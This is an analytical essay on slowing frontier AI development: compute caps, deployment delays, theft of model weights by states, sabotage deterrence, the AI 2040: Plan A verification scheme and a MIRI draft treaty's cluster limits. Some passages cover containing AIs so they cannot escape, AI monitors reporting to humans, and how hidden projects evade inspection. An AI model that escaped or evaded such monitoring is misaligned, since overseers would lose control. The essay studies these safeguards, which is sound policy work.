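The second option divides up each company's compute. At least 70 percent would go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable through training, experiments and AI copies doing research. Auditors with the access of a trusted employee would check the shares. For the safety share, they would check that the company had published its code and results. They wouldn't have to decide whether a project counted as safety research,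 which the group thinks a regulator would find very difficult because most projects will probably be a mixture. A company that slipped capabilities work into the 25 percent would be paying for research that its competitors could use. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either could turn customer compute back into research compute.

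The group would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked. Even then, it assumes the safety work would advance capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute.

Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. They could still sell newer models to customers. The group recommends adopting either this rule or the split, but not both. The last option caps risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by independent assessors. The group thinks this would be the best option if governments ran it well, but also the hardest to run.

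By November, members of the group were proposing a looser limit on capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that auditors verify the figures, and that companies then shift compute away from capabilities. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, a delay they think is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over.

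### When the thief does more research than the labs

Suppose the thief and the labs run the same model equally efficiently, and both divide their research compute between copies and experiments in the same proportions. Then whoever has more research compute runs more research copies, and the thief is ahead when:

thief's research compute > cap's share × labs' total compute

If the American labs have 10 units of compute in total, a 5 percent cap leaves them 0.5 units for capabilities research. IFP's estimates of the American advantage in newly added compute range from just under 4 to 31 times, depending on how many American chips reach China. An outsider with 1/31 of the labs' compute has 0.32 units, so it can't match their research compute even if it uses every chip for research. An outsider with a quarter of their compute has 2.5 units, five times what the cap allows the labs.

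The actual ratio is probably between these. Epoch AI's figures for total compute imply an American advantage of about sevenfold, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about ninefold.

| Outsider's compute, as a share of the labs' | Units | Share of its chips needed to match a 5 percent cap | Share needed to match a 15 percent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/31 | 0.32 | More than all | More than all |
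| 1/9 | 1.11 | 45 percent | More than all |
| 1/7 | 1.43 | 35 percent | Slightly more than all |
| 1/4 | 2.5 | 20 percent | 60 percent |

The Chinese government could probably take a tenth of the country's chips without much disruption, but it would then fall short of the American labs in every row of the table. In an emergency it might be able to take half. It would then overtake labs under a 5 percent cap in every row but the first, and would still trail labs under a 15 percent cap in every row. If safety research did add the equivalent of another 5 percent, labs under the 5 percent cap would effectively be using 10 percent of their compute, and a country with a seventh of their compute would need 70 percent of its chips to match them.

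Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its compute, not its research lead of a few months, because more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments as AI improves. He concludes that the United States has room to slow down. But compute speeds up research only if labs are allowed to use it for that. If a cap limited American labs to spending 5 percent of their compute on research, labs with nine times China's compute would have less than half as much research compute as China would if it put all of its compute into research. The American labs would still have their chips, though, and could return them to research if Washington lifted the cap.

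### What these ratios hide

The ratios compare countries, but a cap would apply to labs. American compute includes the chips of cloud providers, social media companies and many others that don't build frontier models. If the capped labs held half of it, they would have 5 units rather than 10, and a 5 percent cap would leave them with 0.25 units. The outsider with 0.32 units could then match them with about four-fifths of its chips.

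The capped labs also compete with one another. Three equal labs sharing 0.5 units would have 0.17 each, so a single Chinese project with 0.32 units would be nearly twice the size of any of them. Parrack says one possible weakness of the case for slowing down is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. The labs would probably duplicate some of each other's work, and Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

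Training also uses part of the labs' allowance. Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* cites an estimate, covering only one lab in one year, that final training runs use about a tenth of research compute. At that rate, a lab that had spent 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research would have spent about 6 percent of its total on final training runs. That exceeds the entire 5 percent allowance, so under the cap the lab would have to choose between smaller training runs and almost no research. A thief with a finished model doesn't face that choice until it wants to train a better one.

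Publication would also help China, because anyone there could read the results of the 25 percent. The AI Futures Project would, however, let companies withhold code that revealed a model's architecture. The group is warier of wider openness in a purely American slowdown than in an international one, but says this depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

The formula leaves out some factors that favor the labs. Chinese chips are weaker at training than at running copies of a model, so a thief with the same nominal research compute would probably run fewer useful experiments than a lab, and extra copies would spend more time waiting for results.

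Auditors' errors could matter as much as any of these. On the website for their proposal, Dean and Larsen say stricter auditing could limit errors to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to evade it. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a lab with a 5 percent cap could be using 11 percent for capabilities undetected. This would weaken the slowdown but also make it harder for a thief to overtake the lab.

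### The newest model under the nine-month rule

The nine-month rule leaves the labs with as much research compute as before but delays their use of their best models for research. A thief who copied a new model as soon as it was trained could use it for research up to nine months before its developer could. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every seven months, the thief's model could handle tasks nearly two and a half times as long as the model the developer was using for research.

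The labs would still have many more copies. They would have 6.4 of their 10 units (64 percent) in research, against 0.71 for an outsider that had a seventh of their compute and used half of it. Nine times as many copies might be worth more than a newer model if the work divided easily into small tasks. They would be worth much less if the newer model could do things the older one couldn't, such as designing experiments without help.

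The thief gains most in a fast takeoff, when AI improves so quickly that models nine months apart differ enormously. The rule also slows the labs most in that case, which the AI Futures Project considers one of the rule's merits. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would have less reason to object to the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

A delay could apply to a lab's own use of a new model but not to its customers' use. The AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that the public would get each model before the developer used it for research, because society would have time to respond. But a Chinese company with a fraudulent account would get it then too. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also considers "uniform" delays, which would cover outside use as well as a company's own. Under those, stealing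 the weights would be the only way to get the newest model early. The post favors caps slightly, if at all, and suggests that combining caps and delays would be best if political feasibility were no obstacle, since a cap takes effect immediately and a delay has more lasting benefits. The combination would also be the best of the likely outcomes for a thief, because the labs would have fewer and weaker copies.

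The thief gains less from a shorter wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, starting in January 2027, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain and would prefer a longer wait.

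### More time to steal, or less to steal

Calero thinks a slowdown is most useful in a "critical window", when AI is close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study it but not yet dangerous itself. A six-month pause before the window would gain little, since chips and algorithms would keep improving and the labs would quickly catch up. Calero therefore proposes a yearly cap on each company's research compute, with a progressive tax just below it and a separate limit on the size of training runs. Companies could get a higher cap with an approved case that they could manage faster progress safely.

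A model in the critical window is also worth stealing. Calero warns that spending longer there gives thieves more time to take the weights, and could do more harm than good if the time isn't used well. Calero also concedes that caps on individual companies would restrain only the leaders and let others catch up. As algorithms and chips improved, it would become cheaper to reach the level at which the leaders had stopped, and rival countries might eventually pass it despite the cap.

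The AI Futures Project expects that if American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. American companies are far from being able to keep out state hackers, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might get it almost immediately afterward. The group thinks that slowing down while improving security as fast as possible might even leave the United States with a larger lead once AI became superhuman.

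These arguments differ partly because Calero counts time spent at one level of capability, while the AI Futures Project looks at how capable the models are on a given date. Suppose a state has a 30 percent chance each year of stealing a lab's best model, and the lab needs two years to build an isolated facility. The chance of a theft before the facility is ready is 51 percent whether the lab races or slows down, but if it races, the thief gets a more capable model. If the lab instead builds nothing and spends a third year at the same level, the chance rises to 66 percent and the thief gets the same model. Isolated buildings and better chips take a fairly fixed time to build, so slowing down should help as long as the companies are building them. The year that Larsen and Dean expect to gain from a cap would end around the start of 2028, barely reaching the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or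 2029 even if companies started work immediately.

According to the AI Futures Project, a cap that holds the capabilities share constant gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the risk of losing control is higher and AI can help more with safety research. It sees one reason to prefer the time early, which is that weaker models leave competitors less to take if protection against theft and distillation is poor. An American government would therefore have reason to slow down early, rather than wait, if it expected the weights to be stolen.

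### How much lead there is to spend

The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China caught up. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It therefore thinks an American slowdown could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

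Theft could make that year much shorter. The estimate assumes that China would have to close the gap through its own research and whatever it had already copied. If China stole the best American model on the day of the halt, it would catch up as soon as its engineers could run the model, which takes about a month in AI 2027. Washington would still have far more chips, but unless it knew about the theft, it would think it had ten months to spare and have little reason to end the slowdown in time to use them.

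Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, calls slowing down unilaterally while ahead "burning a lead" and points out that it gains no more time than the lead itself. He is more hopeful about China slowing down too. Suppose two countries each face a 50 percent risk of extinction if they build superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race as well. If it expects restraint, racing would raise its own risk from 10 to 50 percent, so restraint can be the better choice even without an agreement. This is more promising than an arms race in which each side gains by building regardless of what the other does. But restraint depends on each side being fairly sure that the other has slowed down, and the possibility of secret theft makes that harder for Washington.

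Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of China's, and argues for keeping and lengthening that lead. It says the lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stopped chip smuggling, the use of overseas data centers, and distillation. It argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without enough safety work, and governments might be reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic also thinks that talks with China on AI safety would go best if America had a large lead.

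This is an argument against letting a cap use up the lead, but also for better chip controls, which would make a cap safer. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. At that ratio, China would need 55 percent of its chips to match American labs capped at 5 percent of American compute, compared with 20 percent at a ratio of four. In his essays, Amodei wants both slower progress and strict export controls. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That would fit within the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for, but not within the current lead of several months, and a single theft could erase most of either lead.

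Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

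Most safety laws pose no such dilemma. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts their cost at 1 to 2 percent of a training run, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. Gan's (2026) economic model, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, suggests that labs could do more safety research without slowing down if they took the compute from customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, this could cut it to 51 percent in the model, within a percentage point of the result from the best rule tested that also takes compute from capabilities research. The labs would keep all their research compute, so the thief would not catch up any faster. The result depends heavily on how well extra safety research works in the model, and a 51 percent chance of catastrophe would probably not persuade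 Lifland.

### Threatening sabotage

A government that capped its own labs could also try to stop an outsider from taking advantage by threatening its data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by the director of the Center for AI Safety, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of a data company, proposes a form of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert acts, including stealing weights, and escalate to open cyberattacks or missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that a company could secure its information against a superpower.

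Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation without human involvement should provoke an attack. They write that under most projections, rivals would have months to years to respond before such a fleet produces superintelligence. The data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, and the supply chains for AI chips are fragile. They also argue that the threat of sabotage works even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

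Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough. Counting chips and data centers can miss better algorithms, as American officials found when DeepSeek released R1. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and many labs at many sites are harder to watch than one. Arnold thinks American agencies would have more trouble getting into Chinese labs than Chinese agencies would have getting into American ones. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Closer spying would help, but it would also let a state steal what it finds, so monitoring could look like an attempt to get ahead.

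A silent theft would be very hard to detect because the thief skips the long training run that foreign agencies might notice. The thief's data centers would hold the same chips and draw roughly the same power as before. The chips' work could pass for ordinary inference, and a government could spread it over several cities. Washington would probably need an informant or an intercepted message to learn that copies of the stolen model were doing AI research, and by then they might have been at it for months. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of the time available to respond is little help if no one notices when that time starts.

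They reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that talks and verification would improve visibility. A verified American cap might help Beijing see what American labs are doing, but it wouldn't give Washington any information about China. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends audited disclosures that would let companies show credibly how much of their compute goes to AI research, which could reassure Beijing that they weren't racing.

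Deterrence and security also conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. On this view, some vulnerability to theft helps keep the peace. A unilateral cap makes theft more valuable, but many of the measures that would protect the weights, such as isolated networks and vetted suppliers, would also make spying and sabotage harder.

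If the United States detected a theft, it would have a target and a reason to act. It couldn't delete every copy of the weights, so it would have to disable enough chips to limit their use. Cyberattacks might do little against an isolated site, as in the AI 2027 scenario, and other options include bombing data centers in a country with nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt superintelligence development, questions whether sabotage could slow progress enough to make the threat credible. It also argues that the warning lines are unclear and hard to monitor. Carlsmith thinks a regime based on sabotage looks dangerously unstable, partly because countries might learn to defend against it.

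Lifting the cap is a more believable threat, because Washington could do it without attacking anyone. Labs that went from 5 percent back to 64 percent would have nearly 13 times as much research compute, and a thief who knew this might prefer to run only a few copies and keep them secret. The threat would be weaker if the thief's research had already produced a better model than the labs had. Lifting the cap would also end the slowdown, even if China had only a few thousand copies running and was months from overtaking anyone.

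## The hidden project in AI 2040: Plan A

The United States could slow its own AI labs without giving up its lead if China accepted the same limits and Washington could tell whether Beijing was keeping to them. The AI Futures Project described what such a deal might look like in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. It is another year-by-year story with technical supplements, but the group says in its announcement that this one is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the two governments agree to slow down when American companies are about a year from superintelligence, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. The group puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 percent.

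AI 2040: Plan A assumes that neither government would trust the other, so it devotes much of its analysis to what a secret state project could achieve.

### How the agreement works

The US and Chinese governments would begin by taking joint control of new chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the plan, calls this easy because the few companies and factories that make AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries that the two can put heavy pressure on. The two governments would tell these chipmakers to supply only licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check.

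Next the governments would locate the chips that companies already own. Most are in data centers too big to hide, and sales records should lead to most of the others. Owners would then move their chips to licensed data centers, called whitesites, which the other country's auditors could inspect. Engineers would need one or two years to develop equipment for monitoring what the chips do. The equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

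Companies could keep training and selling models in these data centers. They would have to publish their training methods and, in real time, the logs of their research clusters, so that rivals and foreign governments could object to anything dangerous. Each government would regulate its own companies. The governments would jointly cap how capable models could be, enforce the cap by monitoring chips, and raise it until the mid-2030s, when they would stop at about the level of the best human experts. Most progress before then would come from adding chips, because regulators would hold back new algorithms.

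### Looking for undeclared clusters

Inspectors would have to confirm that companies used their declared chips as they said. They could, for example, test whether a declared model produced the outputs on record, or repeat its safety evaluations. They would also have to rule out large amounts of undeclared computing, either on spare capacity in known data centers or on undiscovered chips.

A state can look for hidden chips without the other side's permission. Satellites can pick up large buildings and waste heat, analysts can look for unexplained power use, and insiders may talk. But inspections require the other government's consent. Location checks built into the chips, as in Aguirre's proposal, would also help, though anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Since every method can fail, the best protection is to use several that fail for different reasons, so that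 a cheating state has to defeat them all.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* recommends a similar mix of measures. Governments would track nearly all chips from the first day and protect and reward researchers who report secret work, and the United States and China could demand inspections of suspicious sites.

AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group, describes the Chinese government building a secret data center under a hydroelectric power station and filling it with smuggled chips. It estimates how much power the site would need and how fast its AI would improve. The site has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, which would draw 400 to 500 megawatts at the ratio of power to chips in AI 2027. The project is a hundred times the size of the clusters that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably hide. Splitting it into a hundred small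 sites would make it harder to find from its heat and power use, but would require many more people who could give the secret away.

### How much a state could hide

The published estimates of hidden computing power seem to conflict, partly because they are shares of different totals. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and applies the remaining 1.5 percent to China's stock. The figure of 500,000 H100 equivalents comes from an author's reply to a reader in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. The reply puts the world's total at about 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them doing AI research. The hidden project would then have 0.25 percent of the world's compute, or 0.5 percent of the compute used for AI research.

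Neither share can be compared directly with 1.5 percent of China's chips. According to Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, China has about 8 percent of the world's compute before the deal. That is 16 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so 500,000 is about 3 percent. But the inspectors would count somewhat later, when the stock was larger. If it had doubled by then, 1.5 percent would be 480,000, close to the author's figure.

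| Total | H100 equivalents | 1.5 percent of it | 500,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, start of 2029 | 200 million | 3 million | 0.25 percent |
| World's AI research, start of 2029 | 100 million | 1.5 million | 0.5 percent |
| China, start of 2029 | 16 million | 240,000 | 3.1 percent |
| China, if the stock doubled before the count | 32 million | 480,000 | 1.6 percent |

Kokotajlo's own figure, that about 1 percent of useful compute is outside large data centers, includes the servers of small companies, which nobody would be hiding for a government. It therefore doesn't measure how much compute governments are hiding.

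The true number could be much higher than 500,000. In the online discussion *additional research for plan a*, a commenter cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100 equivalents for a secret project. Inspectors also can't know that they have found 98.5 percent of the chips unless they know the total. If Chinese factories had made 5 percent more chips than their records showed, and the government had kept the extra ones, it would have 1.6 million chips beyond the recorded 32 million.

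### Why the hidden project would be slow

One reader of the plan was baffled that the hidden project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. The deal takes effect when the leading companies are only a year from superintelligence, and it makes almost all research public. Yet by the reader's count, the hidden project would reach the level of the best human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044.

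An author replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and that a hidden project would have far less of it than an ordinary one. Forethought cites a rule of thumb from the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A company with a quarter of the world's research compute in early 2029 would have 25 million H100 equivalents, 50 times the hidden project's 500,000. By that rule, the hidden project would need about 15 years to do a year of the company's work, which is close to the reader's dates. With 1.5 million H100 equivalents, it would need only about seven years, so the expectation of more than a decade depends on the smaller figure.

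Leaked algorithms would shorten these times. Kokotajlo says a secret project is "probably stealing a lot of its progress" from the open ones. The group wants progress to come mainly from more chips, partly because a hidden project can use published ideas but not other people's data centers. It also wants regulators to steer companies toward methods that work only at large scale.

Some readers thought the plan was still too open. One argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make a modest cluster dangerous, and wanted governments to restrict publication by law. An author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it with enough political support. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's labs in private, both governments would still learn any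 dangerous method and could use it secretly.

Kokotajlo also answers worries about hidden projects more generally. He argues that if a project with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months. People who fear small projects should therefore be even more alarmed by the present race, he says, while people who think compute limits progress should expect an agreement to be easier to enforce. This argument is good when both projects start from the same point and do their own work, but much weaker if the hidden project can steal the big companies' finished models.

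### Starting from stolen weights

AI 2040: Plan A explains the slow timetable in terms of chips and algorithms. One reader asked whether anyone other than China's Ministry of State Security might steal the weights and leak them to others, but no author answered in that discussion.

A theft before the deal might already be part of the estimate, since the reader's objection assumes that the hidden project starts with models about as good as the leading companies'. If it started with Chinese models six months behind, a project that needs 13 years for one year's work would take more than six years to make up the difference. Stolen weights would save it most of that time. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already deeply penetrated all the American AI companies.

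The models in the inspected data centers in the mid-2030s would help the hidden project much more. By the reader's dates, the project would not have a model at that level until about 2043, and would then need only about another year to reach superintelligence. If it got the weights in 2036, it would skip seven years of work. The step to superintelligence would probably take longer than a year, because fewer algorithms would have leaked by then, but the project could still finish before 2040. The inspected companies would have vastly more chips, but the agreement would forbid them to go beyond the ceiling, so only the hidden project would be trying to build something better.

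The size of the stolen model would limit how many copies the project could run, and progress through added compute would tend to produce very large models. If the model needed ten times as much compute per token as DeepSeek V3, 500,000 H100 equivalents could run at most about 535,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each, based on the output DeepSeek reported for its chips in 2025. If it needed a thousand times as much, they could run about 5,000. Even 5,000 copies would give a secret project formidable research capacity if they were as good as the best human researchers.

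Theft would also make the project easier to keep going. A commenter on the plan noted that AI chips probably break down after about five years of use, and a hidden project couldn't easily replace them. That would be a serious problem over 13 years but much less of one over two or three. A state might also leave its hidden chips switched off until it had a model worth running, which would make them harder to detect through satellite images or power use.

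### Keeping the weights inside

Astral Codex Ten describes the barriers at the inspected data centers as a way to keep the AIs from escaping, but they could also stop a thief. The data centers' links to the outside would be so slow that sending out the weights would take decades, and guards would search people going in and out for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

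Like the SL5 limits on outgoing data, such slow links would be hard to combine with heavy use of the models. For a 10-terabyte file to take 20 years to send, a data center would have to limit outgoing data to about 16 kilobytes a second. That is about 4,000 tokens a second, the output of 40 copies writing 100 tokens a second each. For a file a hundred times as large, the same rule would allow 4,000 copies. But in the story, millions of these AIs or more work throughout the economy, so the data centers that serve customers must have much faster links. The limit would suit sites that do only research and need to send out only a few results.

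The searches might not stop a government from taking weights from its own country's companies. The ceiling rises in step for both countries, so Chinese companies would have models about as capable as the American ones. If the Chinese government could get a copy from a Chinese data center, it would not need to steal one from an American data center. Its own guards might then help with the theft, and the searches would protect the weights only if foreign inspectors took part and couldn't be kept away.

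The plan's choice of data center locations may make stealing weights harder. The United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. This arrangement is meant to let each side seize or destroy the other's chips without attacking its home territory. Chinese agents who copied weights from a Chinese data center would also have to get them out of the host country.

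Other measures would make stolen or copied models less useful. Public models would be made deliberately bad at AI research, so the hidden project would gain less by distilling them. Forethought suggests designing the open projects' software and chips for each other, so that the software runs very inefficiently on a hidden cluster. The suggestion concerns leaked algorithms, but stolen weights would be hard to run for the same reason. One commenter asked the group to estimate how much information could leak through the monitored channels, as it does for the share of chips that inspectors would find. Without that estimate, it's hard to say whether a theft of the weights is less likely than the 13-year project that AI 2040: Plan A models.

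### Threatening to destroy the declared chips

The plan's last safeguard is called mutually assured compute destruction. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country, which could also seize or wreck the data centers abroad. Chips from before the deal would stay in storage, safe from this threat. If the agreement collapsed, each country would have roughly the computing power it had when the deal began.

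The hidden cluster would also be out of reach, so the United States would have to punish China by destroying China's declared chips. Forethought doubts that it would. The fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear first strike would here discourage the United States from carrying out its threat, since China would answer by destroying American data centers. By the 2030s, the destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, which means most of the physical economy. A cheating country could also copy the weights and algorithms out of its data centers just before losing them, and keep its lead in the race to rebuild.

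Davidson mainly worries that the agreement would make a failure more dangerous. He calculates from the group's figures that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the same rule of thumb, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. He would start by banning new chips and factories while letting software improve slowly, though he admits that software is more likely to leak to hidden projects.

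Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A along those lines, but he still prefers his own because governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm. He suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger numbers of familiar ones, and spare chips would let companies use safety methods that need ten times as much compute. He also concedes that governments might not carry out the threat if the danger seemed moderate. He thinks they would still be better off than in an unrestrained race, because they would have had years to study the risks.

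Stolen weights strengthen Davidson's objection more than Kokotajlo's reply. A cheating country with a copy outside the inspected data centers would lose far less when the declared chips were shut down, and its rival would know this before deciding whether to order the shutdown. China would still be short of chips, since the stored chips would give the United States ten times as many. But China would already have a working model on a cluster the United States might not have found, while the other countries were still taking their chips out of storage.

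### Would both governments sign?

Other critics doubt that the deal would ever be made. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions likely to attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are those most likely to put off Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment, and better inspections can't fix a bargain that one side finds unacceptable. Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout, but on the shares that Forethought reports, that lead would shrink from ten times China's compute to less than twice as much by 2040.

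The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has detailed rules for destroying chips but none for settling disputes before it comes to that. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban a new technique. The critic also doubts that China, which leads in many industries and is only about eight months behind in AI, would think it needed such an invasive treaty. A Plan A author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. Even muddling through with open research, the author argued, would be better than the present situation. The author granted that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up or didn't see the danger.

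The critique also attacks the plan's surveillance, which would let monitors read nearly everything people and businesses asked an AI. Only 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide, running relatively weak models, could serve customers with a guarantee that no records were kept. The author said the plan would still work with a much larger private share. That would partly answer the privacy complaint but also increase the computing that inspectors couldn't examine, and 100,000 H100 equivalents is already a fifth of the hidden project's size.

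Kokotajlo now wishes that, at the start of the story, the United States had adopted regulation and then invited China to match it. He thinks China would take the offer more seriously if the United States had already accepted some of the burden.

One commenter would go further than Plan A and dismantle the world's advanced chip factories, so that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years if the agreement failed. An author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little while the open projects kept advancing, could eventually gain a real advantage in a world that had given up AI. The commenter put the chance that spies would find such a project above 70 percent and expected the other powers to bomb it. They also doubted that either government would start one, since both would be afraid of AI by then.

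The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises are some evidence against that last point. In about four of roughly a hundred games, the players reached an international agreement to stop or slow AI, but the United States, China or both secretly kept developing it with smuggled chips.

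## Hobbyists and criminals under MIRI's draft treaty

The cheaters in AI 2040: Plan A are governments with hundreds of thousands of chips. A hobbyist or criminal with the same stolen weights might have a dozen. Inspectors can't search every home and office, so an agreement has to exempt chip clusters below some size. That cutoff largely determines what people could do with the weights if they leaked to many small users.

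The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a compute cap. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require members to register every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents.

### Why sixteen chips

The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in every other country. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and inspectors would have to approve any smaller run above 10²² FLOP. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on better algorithms. Within 120 days, every cluster above the size limit would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Chips would count as one cluster if they are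 in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a task together over any network.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A cluster that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is too slow for most forbidden training. A limit below 16 would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They say even a limit of 16 will be hard to enforce and might have to fall to eight.

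The threshold would also have to keep falling if algorithms kept improving. At a threefold improvement a year, 16 chips could do three years from now what takes 432 today. To get the same assurance, inspectors would then have to look for clusters with less computing power than a single H100. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly for this reason. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

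The draft limits training and research but lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. They thought that running the models available in August 2025 would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help suggests that models are close to that point.

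Such a model would also weaken the ban on research. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the ban partly because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview many of them. Copies of a stolen model would add researchers whom inspectors could not interview.

### What fits in an unregistered cluster

The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but suppose a stolen frontier model has two trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the model, and the owner would not have to register the cluster. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 2 terabytes and needs 25 H100s, which is over the limit.

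| Model | Size of weights | H100s needed to hold it | Fits in 16 H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed model, 2 trillion weights at 4 bits | 1 terabyte | 13 | Yes |
| Assumed model, 2 trillion weights at 8 bits | 2 terabytes | 25 | No |
| Kimi K3, as downloaded | 1.56 terabytes | 20 | No |
| Agent-3 in AI 2027 | 10 terabytes | 125 | No |

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, is a real example of about this size. According to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights and Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, which would come to 1.4 terabytes. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, presumably because Moonshot stored some parts at higher precision.

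These figures apply to H100s, and other chips have more memory for the same arithmetic speed. The original draft counted only speed. Huawei's figures for its Atlas 950 SuperPoD imply about 140 gigabytes per chip, and each chip counts as half an H100, so an owner could have kept 32 of them unregistered. Together they would have had 4.5 terabytes of memory, almost three times what Kimi K3 needs. In April 2026 MIRI extended the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The change was meant to prevent secret training, but it also limits the size of the models that unregistered clusters can run. An owner could now keep at most nine of the Huawei chips unregistered.

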